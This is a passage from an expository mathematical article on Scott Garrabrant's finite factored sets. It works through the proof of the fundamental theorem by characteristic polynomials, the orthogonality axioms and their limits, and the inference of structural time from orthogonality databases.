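| x ∩ y ∩ z | in (x ∩ z)_C | in (y ∩ z)_D | αβ |

Here α and γ are the probabilities of the two conditions on C, and β and δ are those of the two conditions on D. In a product distribution, the factors in C are independent of those in D, so the probabilities multiply as the last column shows. Both P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z) and P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z) equal αβγδ, which proves soundness. The argument doesn't involve dividing by P(z), so it also covers events of probability zero.

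For example, suppose that R, T and U are three independent bits and z is the event that R and T match. Given z, the history of R is {R, T} and the history of U is {U}. So α is the probability that R and T are both 0, γ is the probability that they match, β is the probability that U = 0, and δ is 1. If C were {R}, which does not disintegrate z, the first row of the table would be false.

### Characteristic polynomials

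Completeness, the converse, is harder to prove. The proof has to go from equations between probabilities to a fact about which factors X and Y depend on. Garrabrant connects the two by treating the probabilities of the factors' parts as unknowns.

Introduce one variable for each part of each factor. For the two bits, let a₀ and a₁ be the variables for K = 0 and K = 1, and let b₀ and b₁ be those for L = 0 and L = 1. The characteristic polynomial of an event E is

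Q(E) = ∑ ∏ [s]_b,

where the sum runs over the elements s of E, the product runs over the factors b, and [s]_b now stands for the variable that belongs to that part. Each element of E contributes one term, which contains one variable from every factor.

| Event | Characteristic polynomial | Factored form |
|---|---|---|
| all outcomes | a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ + a₁b₁ | (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) |
| K = 0 | a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ | a₀(b₀ + b₁) |
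| L = 0 | a₀b₀ + a₁b₀ | (a₀ + a₁)b₀ |
| the bits match | a₀b₀ + a₁b₁ | does not factor |
| at least one bit is 0 | a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ | does not factor |
| K = 0 and the bits match | a₀b₀ | a₀ · b₀ |

Two different elements differ on at least one factor, so their terms are different. Every coefficient is therefore 1, and we can recover an event from its polynomial. The empty event has the polynomial 0.

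If we put in the probabilities from a product distribution, Q(E) takes the value P(E). Garrabrant notes that only product distributions have this property, since applying it to single outcomes gives the definition of a product distribution. The variables for a factor need not add up to 1, so the polynomial for all outcomes is (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁), which becomes 1 when we put in probabilities.

Conditional independence now has a polynomial counterpart. For parts x, y and z, consider the difference

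Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) · Q(z) − Q(x ∩ z) · Q(y ∩ z).

Garrabrant subtracts in the other order, which only changes the sign. For K and M with no condition, take x to be K = 0 and y to be the event that the bits match, and let z be the whole set. The difference is

a₀b₀ · (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) − a₀(b₀ + b₁) · (a₀b₀ + a₁b₁).

Both products contain a₀(b₀ + b₁). Taking it out leaves b₀(a₀ + a₁) − a₀b₀ − a₁b₁, which equals a₁(b₀ − b₁), so the difference is

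a₀ · a₁ · (b₀ + b₁) · (b₀ − b₁).

With a₁ = p, a₀ = 1 − p, b₁ = q and b₀ = 1 − q, this becomes p(1 − p)(1 − 2q), as before. For K and L, with y now the event L = 0, the difference is

a₀b₀ · (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁) − a₀(b₀ + b₁) · (a₀ + a₁)b₀.

The two products contain the same factors in a different order, so they cancel whatever values the variables have.

Other pairs of partitions of the two-bit set give the following differences, up to sign.

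| Partitions | Condition | Difference | Product distributions that make it zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| K and L | none | 0 | all |
| K and M | none | a₀a₁(b₀ + b₁)(b₀ − b₁) | those with a fair second bit or a certain first bit |
| L and M | none | b₀b₁(a₀ + a₁)(a₀ − a₁) | those with a fair first bit or a certain second bit |
| K and L | M | a₀a₁b₀b₁ | those in which at least one bit is certain |

One polynomial per row is enough, because each of these partitions has only two parts and choosing other parts changes at most the sign. The last row is the collider case. Only the pair K and L with no condition is orthogonal, and only in that row is the difference the zero polynomial.

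### Irreducible factors and blocks

The table of events suggests a connection between factoring a polynomial and dividing up the factors of F. The polynomial for the event K = 0 is the product of a piece about K and a piece about L, and {K} disintegrates the event. The polynomial for matching bits does not split into a product, and neither {K} nor {L} disintegrates that event.

For a set C of factors, let Q_C(E) be the polynomial with one term for each combination in the projection of E onto C. If C disintegrates E and D is the set of the other factors, every combination in the projection onto C occurs in E with every combination in the projection onto D. Multiplying out Q_C(E) · Q_D(E) therefore gives exactly one term for each element of E, and

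Q(E) = Q_C(E) · Q_D(E).

For the converse, suppose that E is not empty and that Q(E) = G · H for some polynomials G and H. Each variable has degree at most 1 in Q(E), so no variable occurs in both G and H. Terms therefore cannot merge or cancel when we multiply G by H. If G contained one variable from a factor and H contained another from the same factor, the product would have a term with two variables from that factor, but Q(E) has no such term. So G contains variables from one set C of factors, and H contains variables from the set D of all the others. Since every coefficient of Q(E) is 1, G equals Q_C(E) and H equals Q_D(E), up to constant multiples. Every combination on C thus occurs with every combination on D, so C disintegrates E.

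So the ways of factoring Q(E) correspond to the ways of disintegrating E. Call a non-empty set of factors a block of E if it disintegrates E and no smaller non-empty set inside it does. Garrabrant shows that every factor of F belongs to exactly one block:

- If two sets disintegrate E, so does their intersection. If one set disintegrates E, so does the set of all factors outside it.
- For a given factor b, the intersection of all the disintegrating sets that contain b is itself a disintegrating set. Suppose it had a smaller non-empty disintegrating set inside it. Either that smaller set or the remainder would contain b and disintegrate E, although the intersection was already the smallest set to do so. The intersection is therefore a block.
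- Two different blocks cannot overlap, because their intersection would be a smaller disintegrating set inside at least one of them.

Q(E) is therefore the product of the polynomials Q_C(E) for the blocks C of E. Each Q_C(E) is irreducible, meaning it is not a product of two non-constant polynomials. If Q_C(E) were such a product, Q(E) would have a divisor whose variables came from only some of the factors in C. Those factors would then disintegrate E, so C would not be a block.

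With three bits R, T and U, and variables r₀, r₁, t₀, t₁, u₀ and u₁, the event that R and T match has the polynomial

(r₀t₀ + r₁t₁)(u₀ + u₁).

Its blocks are {R, T} and {U}. The event R = 0 has the polynomial r₀(t₀ + t₁)(u₀ + u₁) and three blocks of one factor each. The event that all three bits are equal has the polynomial r₀t₀u₀ + r₁t₁u₁, which is irreducible, so all three factors form a single block. Conditioning on an event makes factors dependent only within a block.

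The history of X given E is always a union of blocks, because it disintegrates E.

### Three equivalent conditions

The central step in Garrabrant's proof is his Lemma 3, which states that three conditions on partitions X, Y and Z are equivalent:

- Orthogonality: X and Y are orthogonal given Z.
- Identity: Q(z) · Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) = Q(x ∩ z) · Q(y ∩ z) for all parts x, y and z.
- Divisibility: Q(z) divides Q(x ∩ z) · Q(y ∩ z) for all parts x, y and z.

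Orthogonality implies the identity by the calculation that proved soundness, with the probabilities α, γ, β and δ replaced by the polynomials Q_C(x ∩ z), Q_C(z), Q_D(y ∩ z) and Q_D(z). The identity implies divisibility, with Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) as the quotient. Garrabrant completes the equivalence by showing that divisibility implies orthogonality. By the lemma, Q(x ∩ y ∩ z) is the only possible quotient, so divisibility is no weaker than the identity, even though it allows any polynomial as the quotient.

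If the equation for conditional independence holds in every product distribution, then the identity between the polynomials must hold. Together with the lemma, this proves completeness.

### From probabilities to polynomials

A polynomial equation can hold at every product distribution without being an identity between polynomials, because the probabilities of a factor's parts must add up to 1. For example, if a₀ and a₁ are the probabilities of one factor's parts and b₀ and b₁ those of another's, then (a₀ + a₁) − (b₀ + b₁) is zero at every product distribution, since both sums equal 1, but it is not the zero polynomial.

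Garrabrant avoids the restriction by giving each variable an arbitrary positive weight, with no condition on the sums. Dividing the weights within each factor by their total makes them add up to 1, so they define a product distribution P.

Let N be the product of these totals, one for each factor. N is also the value of Q(S) at the original weights. Since every term of a characteristic polynomial contains exactly one variable from each factor, dividing the weights by their totals divides every term by N. At the original weights, therefore, Q(E) has the value N · P(E) for every event E. The difference polynomial for x, y and z has the value

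N² · (P(x ∩ y ∩ z) · P(z) − P(x ∩ z) · P(y ∩ z)).

By assumption, the bracket is zero for every product distribution. So the difference polynomial is zero at all positive weights.

We can check this numerically for the pair K and M. Let a₀ = 1, a₁ = 1, b₀ = 3 and b₁ = 1. The totals are 2 and 4, so N = 8, and the probabilities are p = 1/2 and q = 1/4. Then a₀a₁(b₀ + b₁)(b₀ − b₁) = 1 · 1 · 4 · 2 = 8. Dividing by N² = 64 gives 1/8, the difference in probabilities that we found earlier for these values of p and q.

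The positive weights form an open set, because any small enough change to them leaves them all positive. A polynomial that is zero on a non-empty open set must be the zero polynomial. For one variable, this follows because a non-zero polynomial has only finitely many roots. *Factorization in Polynomial Rings*, a text from Columbia University's mathematics department, uses that fact to show that two polynomials over an infinite field are equal if they have the same value everywhere.

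For a polynomial in several variables, we repeat the argument. We pick one variable and write the polynomial in powers of it, so that the coefficients are polynomials in the remaining variables. For any fixed positive values of the remaining variables, this gives a polynomial in one variable with infinitely many roots, so all its coefficients are zero. Each coefficient is therefore a polynomial in one fewer variable that is zero at all positive values of its variables. We repeat this step until only constants remain, and these are all zero.

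The difference polynomial is thus zero for all parts x, y and z, which is the identity in Lemma 3. In particular, Q(z) divides Q(x ∩ z) · Q(y ∩ z).

### From divisibility to disjoint histories

It remains to prove that divisibility implies orthogonality. Suppose divisibility holds but, for some part z of Z, a factor b belongs to the histories of both X and Y given z. Let C be the block of z that contains b, and let g = Q_C(z). Then g is an irreducible factor of Q(z), so it divides Q(x ∩ z) · Q(y ∩ z) for all x and y.

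The proof now uses the fact that irreducible polynomials are prime, which means that if an irreducible polynomial divides a product of two polynomials, it divides at least one of the two. Likewise, if the prime number 3 divides a product of integers, it divides at least one of them. Some number systems lack this property. Among the numbers m + n√−5, where m and n are integers, 2 is irreducible and divides 6 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), but it divides neither factor. Polynomials with real coefficients have the property, in any number of variables, because they factor into irreducible polynomials in only one way, apart from constants and order. Garrabrant uses this standard result without proving it.

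So for each pair of parts x and y, g divides Q(x ∩ z) or Q(y ∩ z). It follows that either g divides Q(x ∩ z) for every x, or g divides Q(y ∩ z) for every y. Otherwise, g would fail to divide Q(x ∩ z) for some x and Q(y ∩ z) for some y, and so could not divide their product.

Suppose g divides Q(x ∩ z) for every x. The argument for the other case is the same with X and Y exchanged. If x ∩ z is not empty, the earlier result about divisors applies to it: since g contains variables from exactly the factors in C, it must equal Q_C(x ∩ z), and C disintegrates x ∩ z. But g is also Q_C(z). So x ∩ z and z have the same projection onto C, and x ∩ z contains every combination of

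- values on C that are possible anywhere in z, and
- values on the other factors that are possible in x ∩ z.

If we take any element of x ∩ z and replace its values on C with those of any other element of z, the result is still in x ∩ z. So the factors outside C determine X within z. They also disintegrate z, because C does. The history of X given z therefore contains no factor from C. This is a contradiction, because b is in both C and that history. The two histories therefore have no factor in common, so X and Y are orthogonal given Z, which completes the proof of the theorem.

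The same argument shows how to compute histories from polynomials. A block of z belongs to the history of X given z exactly when its irreducible polynomial does not divide Q(x ∩ z) for at least one part x of X. For the two bits with no condition, the polynomial for all outcomes is (a₀ + a₁)(b₀ + b₁). Its two irreducible factors correspond to the blocks {K} and {L}.

| Irreducible factor | Block | Divides Q for both parts of K | Divides Q for both parts of L | Divides Q for both parts of M |
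|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ + a₁ | {K} | no | yes | no |
| b₀ + b₁ | {L} | yes | no | no |

Let K and L be the values of two independent bits, and let M be whether they match. The histories of K, L and M are {K}, {L} and {K, L}. K and L are orthogonal because their histories have no factor in common. K and M are not orthogonal because both of their histories contain K. To see that K and M can also be dependent, give the values of the first bit weights a₀ and a₁, and those of the second b₀ and b₁. If K and M were independent for all weights, a₀ + a₁ would divide the product of a₀(b₀ + b₁), the polynomial for K = 0, and a₀b₀ + a₁b₁, the polynomial for matching bits. It does not, because it is irreducible and divides neither polynomial.

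The same method applies to the conditional case in the example where X copies T when R = 0 and U when R = 1, while Y does the reverse. The event R = 0 has the polynomial r₀(t₀ + t₁)(u₀ + u₁). Adding the condition X = 1 gives r₀t₁(u₀ + u₁), and adding Y = 1 instead gives r₀(t₀ + t₁)u₁. Of the factors of the first polynomial, only t₀ + t₁ fails to divide the polynomial for X, and only u₀ + u₁ fails to divide the one for Y, so the histories of X and Y given R = 0 are {T} and {U}. The product of the polynomials for X and Y is divisible by the polynomial for R = 0, as Lemma 3 requires.

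With no condition on R, the difference polynomial for X = 1 and Y = 1 is

−r₀r₁(t₀u₁ − t₁u₀)².

It is not zero, so X and Y are not orthogonal. For probabilities it equals −r(1 − r)(p − q)², the negative of the earlier expression, so the probability that X and Y are both 1 is never higher than independence would predict.

To prove completeness for graphs, Geiger and Pearl constructed a particular normal distribution in which the two variables are dependent. Garrabrant instead shows that if X and Y are not orthogonal given Z, at least one difference polynomial is not the zero polynomial. Some choice of positive weights therefore gives it a non-zero value, and normalizing those weights gives a product distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z.

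That distribution gives every element of S positive probability, so the theorem remains true if we restrict it to product distributions that do the same. In 2024 Garrabrant and colleagues published a second proof and showed that the theorem also holds when restricted to any non-empty open set of product distributions.

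## The axioms that orthogonality obeys

Once we know that some partitions are orthogonal, we can often conclude that others are, without computing more histories or checking any distributions. Theorem 2 of Garrabrant's paper gives five rules for doing so. For any partitions X, Y, Z and W of a finite factored set:

- Symmetry: if X is orthogonal to Y given Z, then Y is orthogonal to X given Z.
- Decomposition: if X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z, then X is orthogonal to Y given Z and to W given Z.
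- Weak union: if X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z, then X is orthogonal to Y given Z ∨ W.
- Contraction: if X is orthogonal to Y given Z and to W given Z ∨ Y, then X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z.
- Composition: if X is orthogonal to Y given Z and to W given Z, then X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z.

The first four are the semigraphoid axioms, which conditional independence also obeys. A relation that obeys composition as well is a compositional semigraphoid.

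The axioms are usually stated, as in Geiger and Heckerman, for disjoint sets of variables, which are combined by union. Garrabrant replaces sets of variables with partitions and union with common refinement, and drops the disjointness condition. X and Y can therefore be the same partition, and either can be a function of the other or of Z.

### Composition and decomposition

Both rules follow from a formula for the history of a joint variable. For any event E,

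h(X ∨ Y | E) = h(X | E) ∪ h(Y | E).

A set of factors that meets the two requirements for X ∨ Y also meets them for X and for Y, so the joint history contains both separate histories. The union of the separate histories also meets the requirements for X ∨ Y, since it determines both X and Y within E and disintegrates E. To prove that it disintegrates E, let C and D be the two histories and let s and t be elements of E. The element with the values of s on C ∪ D and those of t elsewhere is χ_C(s, χ_D(s, t)). Since D disintegrates E, χ_D(s, t) is in E. Since C also disintegrates E, χ_C(s, χ_D(s, t)) is in E.

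For any part z of Z, the history of X given z has no factor in common with h(Y | z) ∪ h(W | z) exactly when it has none in common with either set. Decomposition is one direction of this equivalence and composition is the other. So to show that X is orthogonal to ten variables jointly, we only need to check each one separately. This would not be enough for independence in a single distribution, because X can be independent of each variable without being independent of all ten jointly.

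### When conditioning leaves a history unchanged

Weak union and contraction change the condition, which can make histories larger or smaller. With factors K and L, for example, the history of K is {K}, but it grows to {K, L} given that the bits match and shrinks to the empty set given K = 0. Garrabrant's Lemma 1 describes a case in which the history stays the same. If h(X | E) and h(Y | E) have no factor in common, then

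h(X | y ∩ E) = h(X | E)

for every part y of Y that overlaps E.

Garrabrant proves the lemma with chimera functions, but the reason is easier to see with products. Let C be the history of X given E and D the set of all other factors. Since C disintegrates E, E is the product of its projections E_C and E_D. Within E, Y depends only on factors in D. Learning that the outcome lies in y therefore restricts the values on D but leaves every combination in E_C possible:

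y ∩ E = E_C × (y ∩ E)_D.

So C still disintegrates the event and still determines X, which means that the new history, A, lies inside C.

We also need to show that A contains C. Since A disintegrates y ∩ E and lies inside C, it splits E_C into a product, so it also disintegrates E. To show that A determines X within E, we take two elements of E that agree on A and change their values on D to those of some element of y ∩ E. The changed elements are both in y ∩ E and still agree on A, so they are in the same part of X. Since X depends only on C, the change did not move either element to a different part of X, so the original elements were in the same part too. A therefore meets both requirements for X given E, so it contains C, and the two histories are equal.

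To prove weak union, suppose X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z, and let z and w be overlapping parts of Z and W. By decomposition and Lemma 1, X has the same history given w ∩ z as given z. The history of Y may change, but it stays inside h(Y ∨ W | z). Combining two elements of w ∩ z using that set gives an element of z that agrees with the first on both Y and W, so the set meets both requirements for Y given w ∩ z. Since h(X | z) shares no factor with h(Y ∨ W | z), X and Y are orthogonal given w ∩ z.

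For example, let the factors be three bits R, T and U. Let X be R, let Y be T, and let W record whether T and U match. Conditioning on W enlarges the history of Y from {T} to {T, U}. Y remains orthogonal to X because U was already in the joint history of Y and W.

### Contraction

Contraction needs one more formula, Garrabrant's Lemma 2, which builds a joint history one part at a time:

h(X ∨ Y | E) = h(X | E) ∪ ⋃ h(Y | x ∩ E),

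where the large union runs over the parts x of X that overlap E. Suppose Y copies T when R = 0 and U when R = 1. Then the history of R ∨ Y consists of R itself, T from the case R = 0, and U from the case R = 1.

The left side contains the right side by the argument we used for weak union. For the other direction, let H be the set on the right. Two elements of E that agree on H agree on h(X | E), so they lie in the same part x of X. They also agree on h(Y | x ∩ E), so they lie in the same part of Y. H therefore determines X ∨ Y.

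It remains to show that H disintegrates E. Let C = h(X | E), and let D be the set of all other factors. For each part x, the event x ∩ E is the product of E_D and the projection of x ∩ E onto C. Both C and h(Y | x ∩ E) disintegrate this event, so their union does too. The factors in h(Y | x ∩ E) that are outside C must therefore split E_D into a product. The union of these factors over all parts x also splits E_D. Adding C to this union gives H, so H disintegrates E. This argument covers any number of parts at once, whereas Garrabrant first proves the case of two parts and then extends it.

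We can now prove contraction. Suppose X is orthogonal to Y given Z, and to W given Z ∨ Y. Fix a part z of Z. We want to show that h(X | z) has no factor in common with h(Y ∨ W | z). By Lemma 2,

h(Y ∨ W | z) = h(Y | z) ∪ ⋃ h(W | y ∩ z),

where y runs over the parts of Y that overlap z.

- h(X | z) has no factor in common with h(Y | z), because X is orthogonal to Y given Z.
- For each such y, Lemma 1 gives h(X | z) = h(X | y ∩ z). This set has no factor in common with h(W | y ∩ z), because y ∩ z is a part of Z ∨ Y and X is orthogonal to W given Z ∨ Y.

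So h(X | z) shares no factor with any of the sets on the right. Since z was an arbitrary part of Z, X is orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z.

Since d-separation is sound for every relation that obeys the semigraphoid axioms, we can also use graphs to reason about orthogonality. Geiger and Heckerman add to these axioms the rule that everything is independent of the empty set. The corresponding rule for partitions holds because the trivial partition has an empty history. If we arrange some partitions in a directed acyclic graph so that each is orthogonal to all the earlier ones given its parents, every d-separation in the graph is an orthogonality in the factored set.

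### A proof from the fundamental theorem

Garrabrant and colleagues instead derive the four semigraphoid axioms from soundness and completeness. Under each axiom, if certain independences hold in a distribution, then another independence holds in the same distribution. If the corresponding orthogonalities hold in a factored set, soundness implies that the independences hold in every product distribution. Applying the axiom to each distribution separately shows that its conclusion also holds in every product distribution. Completeness then implies the corresponding orthogonality.

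Garrabrant's proof of the fundamental theorem does not use the five rules, so the derivation is not circular. The derivation is also more general than the direct proof, because any rule of this form that holds in every probability distribution must also hold for orthogonality.

Composition can fail for probabilistic independence. If the second bit is fair, K is independent of L and of M but not of L ∨ M. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove composition separately, from the formula for joint histories.

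The failure is consistent with composition for orthogonality, because K and M are dependent in other product distributions. By the fundamental theorem, composition for orthogonality means that if X is independent of Y and of W given Z in every product distribution, then X is also independent of Y ∨ W given Z in every one. We can't prove this by looking at one distribution at a time.

Garrabrant and colleagues use encryption to illustrate the difference between independence and orthogonality. Let X be a message, Y a string of fair random bits of the same length, and W their bitwise exclusive or, which has a 1 wherever X and Y differ. X is independent of Y and of W, because neither string alone gives any information about the message, but anyone who has both strings can recover it. Two variables are orthogonal when they share no source of randomness. If a factored set generates X and Y from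 separate factors, X is orthogonal to Y but not to W, because W is computed from both X and Y.

### The uniform distribution on four outcomes

Suppose the outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability 1/4. Both bits are then fair, so K, L and M are pairwise independent, although any two of them determine the third.

No factored set has orthogonalities that match these independences exactly. If K were orthogonal to L and to M, composition would make it orthogonal to L ∨ M. Under each of the factorizations {K, L}, {K, M} and {L, M}, one of the three independent pairs is orthogonal and the other two are independent only by coincidence.

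Adding hidden factors does not remove this limitation. If a map sends the elements of a larger factored set to the four outcomes, then K, L and M correspond to partitions of the larger set, and composition applies to those partitions. Graphs have the same limitation, because d-separation also obeys composition.

Garrabrant calls this a major obstacle to inferring causal relations among logical sentences from their probabilities. He had hoped to do this with the probabilities assigned by logical induction, a method he had worked on earlier. He expects the uniform distribution on four outcomes to appear many times in logical induction, at least approximately, and says it is unclear how to infer causes when it does.

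Meek's result for graphs, that coincidences have probability zero, assumes that parameters come from a smooth distribution. That assumption fits some cases poorly, so the problem can still matter. Someone who knows nothing about two unrelated yes-or-no questions may well give each answer probability 1/2, and cipher designers choose fair bits on purpose.

### Why intersection should fail

Orthogonality does not satisfy the intersection axiom, under which X would be orthogonal to Y ∨ W given Z whenever X is orthogonal to Y given Z and W, and to W given Z and Y. The earlier counterexample for independence, in which X, Y and W all equal K, also works for orthogonality, because K is orthogonal to itself given K but not unconditionally.

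Garrabrant and colleagues add the condition that Y and W are different, which excludes this counterexample, but the rule still fails. With the three bits R, T and U as factors, let X = R, Y = R ∨ T and W = R ∨ U. Y and W each determine R, so X is orthogonal to each of them given the other. But X is not orthogonal to Y ∨ W, because Y ∨ W also determines R.

The same argument works whenever two variables have information in common. By Garrabrant's Proposition 25, X is orthogonal to itself given Y exactly when X is a function of Y. Suppose X is a function of Y and also a function of W. Then its history is empty given either one, so X is orthogonal to Y given W and to W given Y. If intersection held, X would be orthogonal to Y ∨ W. By decomposition, X would then be orthogonal to itself and therefore constant. Intersection would thus rule out any non-constant variable that is a function of each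 of two different variables. Such variables are too common for a theory that covers every partition of a set to exclude them.

Intersection does hold when the partitions have no such overlap. Suppose every combination of parts from X, Y, Z and W contains at least one outcome. Then any product distribution that gives every outcome positive probability also gives every combination positive probability. Independence obeys intersection in these distributions, and the fundamental theorem remains true when restricted to them, so the argument from the previous proof shows that orthogonality obeys intersection too.

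The table compares the three relations, following Garrabrant and colleagues.

| Rule | Independence in a single distribution | d-separation in a graph | Orthogonality in a factored set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | holds | holds | holds |
| Decomposition | holds | holds | holds |
| Weak union | holds | holds | holds |
| Contraction | holds | holds | holds |
| Intersection | can fail | holds | can fail |
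| Composition | can fail | holds | holds |

Orthogonality differs from probabilistic independence only on the composition axiom, while d-separation differs from independence on the intersection axiom too. Because of the difference on intersection, a factored set can exactly represent the example of a vector, its mean and a noisy reading of the mean, but a graph on those three variables cannot.

Garrabrant and colleagues also give a smaller example, in which X takes the values 0, 1 and 2, and Y indicates whether X is greater than 0. With a single factor for X, Y is orthogonal to itself given X. In a graph with nodes X and Y, however, X cannot d-separate Y from itself, because the path from Y to Y has no arrows and only Y could block it. This example is less convincing than the one about the mean, because it applies d-separation to overlapping sets of nodes. The standard definition requires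 disjoint sets, and under it the graph X → Y can represent the two variables.

### Whether the list is complete

A list of rules is complete if every other law of the same kind follows from it. Studený proved that no finite list is complete for probabilistic independence, as Sullivant (2007) recounts in *Gaussian conditional independence relations have no finite complete characterization*. *On Axiomatization of Probabilistic Conditional Independencies* (2013) gives another proof of this result, based on the connection between independence and dependencies in databases.

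The semigraphoid axioms still imply every law of independence with at most two premises, as Studený showed in 1994. *Gaussoids are two-antecedental approximations of Gaussian conditional independence structures* (2020) concerns the corresponding question for normal distributions. An infinite list of axioms can also be useful if a computer program can generate it. In *R.E. Axiomatization of Conditional Independence* (2013), Nicholls found a complete list of this kind for a version of conditional independence that concerns knowledge of secrets rather than probabilities. No finite system of rules describes that relation either.

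For orthogonality, the five rules of Theorem 2 are not complete. They do not even imply that every partition is orthogonal to the trivial one, since each rule needs at least one orthogonality to start from. We could add the rule that X is orthogonal to everything given Z whenever X is a function of Z, but the list would still be incomplete. It would not imply the following law:

If X is a function of Y ∨ W and X is orthogonal to Y, then X is orthogonal to every partition that is orthogonal to W.

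The law holds because h(X) lies inside h(Y) ∪ h(W) and shares no factor with h(Y). Therefore h(X) lies inside h(W), so any history that shares no factor with h(W) also shares none with h(X).

To see that the law does not follow from the rules, take the eight outcomes of three bits K, L and V, with M again recording whether K and L match. Consider a relation that contains only these statements:

- K is related to L, and M is related to V, with no condition, and the same holds in reverse order.
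- Any two partitions are related given a third if at least one of them is a function of the third.

This relation obeys all five rules and the added one. K, L, M and V have only two parts each, so decomposition and weak union yield no new statements when applied to the unconditional ones. Each of the four has only one non-trivial partner, so composition and contraction yield no new statements either. But K is a function of L ∨ M and is related to L, while M is related to V, so under the law, K would have to be related to V. Since K is not related to V, this relation is not the orthogonality relation of any factored set.

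Like composition, the law can fail for independence in a single distribution. If both bits are fair, K is independent of both L and M, but it is a function of L ∨ M. The law would then imply that K is independent of itself.

Neither Garrabrant's paper nor the 2024 paper settles whether a longer finite list of axioms would be complete for orthogonality. Studený's theorem does not settle it either, because the laws of independence he considered all carry over to orthogonality but might be derivable from a finite list that includes composition and the law above. There is some reason to doubt that composition would be enough. Independence in normal distributions always obeys composition, but Sullivant proved that no finite list is complete for normal distributions with an invertible covariance matrix. *Causal models have no complete axiomatic characterization* (2008) reports a negative result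 for the independences that directed acyclic graphs represent, and d-separation also obeys composition.

If we know the factors, we don't need a complete list of axioms, because we can compute the histories and compare them. A complete list matters when we know some orthogonalities but not the factored set behind them, and want to know what else must be true. Garrabrant leaves open the closely related question of whether an algorithm can always decide if a given order in time follows from a list of orthogonalities and non-orthogonalities.

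## 2021: inferring order in time from independence

Garrabrant titled the main part of his May 2021 talk, *Finite Factored Sets*, "It's About Time". He wanted to infer orthogonality from observed probabilities, and then use orthogonality to infer which variables come earlier. The second step is purely combinatorial. The first uses the fundamental theorem but also needs an assumption that isn't part of the theorem.

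### Structural time

In a factored set, X is before Y if h(X) is a subset of h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains a factor that h(X) lacks. Garrabrant and colleagues call this relation structural time. If K and L are the factors, both are strictly before M, and neither is before the other. Any function of Y is before Y. Two different partitions are each before the other if they have the same history. For example, M and the partition that records whether both bits are 1 both have the history {K, L}.

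The name reflects the idea that the values of the factors become known one after another. Garrabrant and colleagues claim that if X is before Y, the value of X is always determined no later than the value of Y. This is true if "determined" means that the factors known so far would fix the value whatever values they took. But it can fail for a single outcome. Let Y record whether bits K and L are both 1, so that L is strictly before Y. If K becomes known first and is 0, Y is determined before L is.

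When we turn a directed acyclic graph into a factored set, one node is strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Structural time extends this ancestor relation to all functions of the nodes.

Garrabrant also shows that orthogonality determines the order, because X is before Y exactly when every partition orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If h(X) is contained in h(Y), any history disjoint from h(Y) is also disjoint from h(X). If h(X) is not contained in h(Y), some factor b is in h(X) but not in h(Y). The history of b is {b}, so b is orthogonal to Y but not to X. We cannot apply this test directly to data because it covers all partitions of S, including those that nobody can observe.

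Being before something is weaker than causing it. A reader of the talk gave an example in which Alice learns the numbers inside three sealed envelopes, and Bob learns those three numbers and seven others. Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's however they learn the numbers, because it depends on only some of the envelopes that his depends on. Information passes from Alice to Bob if she opens her three and tells him the numbers, and from Bob to Alice if he opens all ten and tells her three of them. If they each open the envelopes themselves, no information passes between them.

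### Factored set models

Observations may not reveal every factor. Let Ω be the finite set of outcomes that an observer can tell apart. A factored set model of Ω is a factored set F = (S, B) together with a map f from S to Ω. Several elements of S may map to the same outcome, and some outcomes may have no element mapped to them. Each partition X of Ω gives a partition of S, which puts two elements together when f sends them to the same part of X. X is orthogonal to Y, or before Y, in a model when the same is true of the corresponding partitions of S.

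Considering only factorizations of Ω itself would be too restrictive. If Ω has three outcomes, its only factorization has a single factor. The same problem arises on a larger set in the example of two tosses of an unknown coin. An observer who sees the choice of coin and both tosses can distinguish eight outcomes. The earlier model of this example has five binary factors and 32 elements, four for each outcome, because the observer never sees how the tosses would have landed with the other coin. The five factors give five free probabilities. A factorization of the eight outcomes gives only three if it has three factors and four if it has two, so it cannot produce all the same distributions. A factorization with a single factor can produce them all, but then the tosses are not orthogonal given the coin.

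### Orthogonality databases

An orthogonality database D consists of two lists, O and N, of triples (X, Y, Z) of partitions of Ω. A model fits D if X is orthogonal to Y given Z for every triple in O and for no triple in N. D is consistent if at least one model fits it.

According to D, X is strictly before Y only if this is true in every model that fits D. If one model fits, infinitely many do, since we can always add a factor that f ignores. The definition therefore doesn't require us to identify the right model. Adding entries to D can only rule out models, so it never overturns a conclusion. But it can make D inconsistent, in which case every conclusion follows trivially.

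A database is complete if it covers every triple of partitions. A set of four outcomes has 15 partitions and therefore 15³ = 3,375 triples, while a set of eight has 4,140 partitions and about 71 billion triples. Garrabrant's two examples need only two and six entries, respectively.

He also suggests letting f be undefined on some elements, to represent data in which some outcomes have been filtered out. More models fit in that case, so fewer conclusions follow.

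### Two bits

In Garrabrant's Example 1, Ω contains the four outcomes of two bits, and the database has two entries:

- K is orthogonal to M.
- M is not orthogonal to itself.

Since only a constant is orthogonal to itself, the second entry means that M is not constant. The database is consistent, because the factored set with factors K and M fits it if f is the identity map. The database implies that K is strictly before L.

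To prove this, take any model that fits, and let H_K, H_L and H_M be the histories of K, L and M in it.

- K is a function of L ∨ M, so H_K lies inside H_L ∪ H_M. H_K shares no factor with H_M, so it lies inside H_L.
- M is a function of K ∨ L, so H_M lies inside H_K ∪ H_L, and therefore inside H_L.
- H_M is not empty, because M is not constant. Its factors are in H_L but not in H_K, so H_L is strictly larger than H_K.

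The first step in Garrabrant's paper misprints the union sign as an intersection sign. If H_K lay inside H_L ∩ H_M, it would lie inside a set disjoint from it, so K would have to be constant.

Without the second entry, the conclusion would not follow, because a model could produce only the outcomes 00 and 11, which would make K and L the same variable. The database allows K to be constant. In that case L carries the same information as M, and the conclusion is only that a constant comes before a variable. If K is not constant, the same proof shows that M is strictly before L. We can therefore identify L as the effect, which we could not do from the partitions alone.

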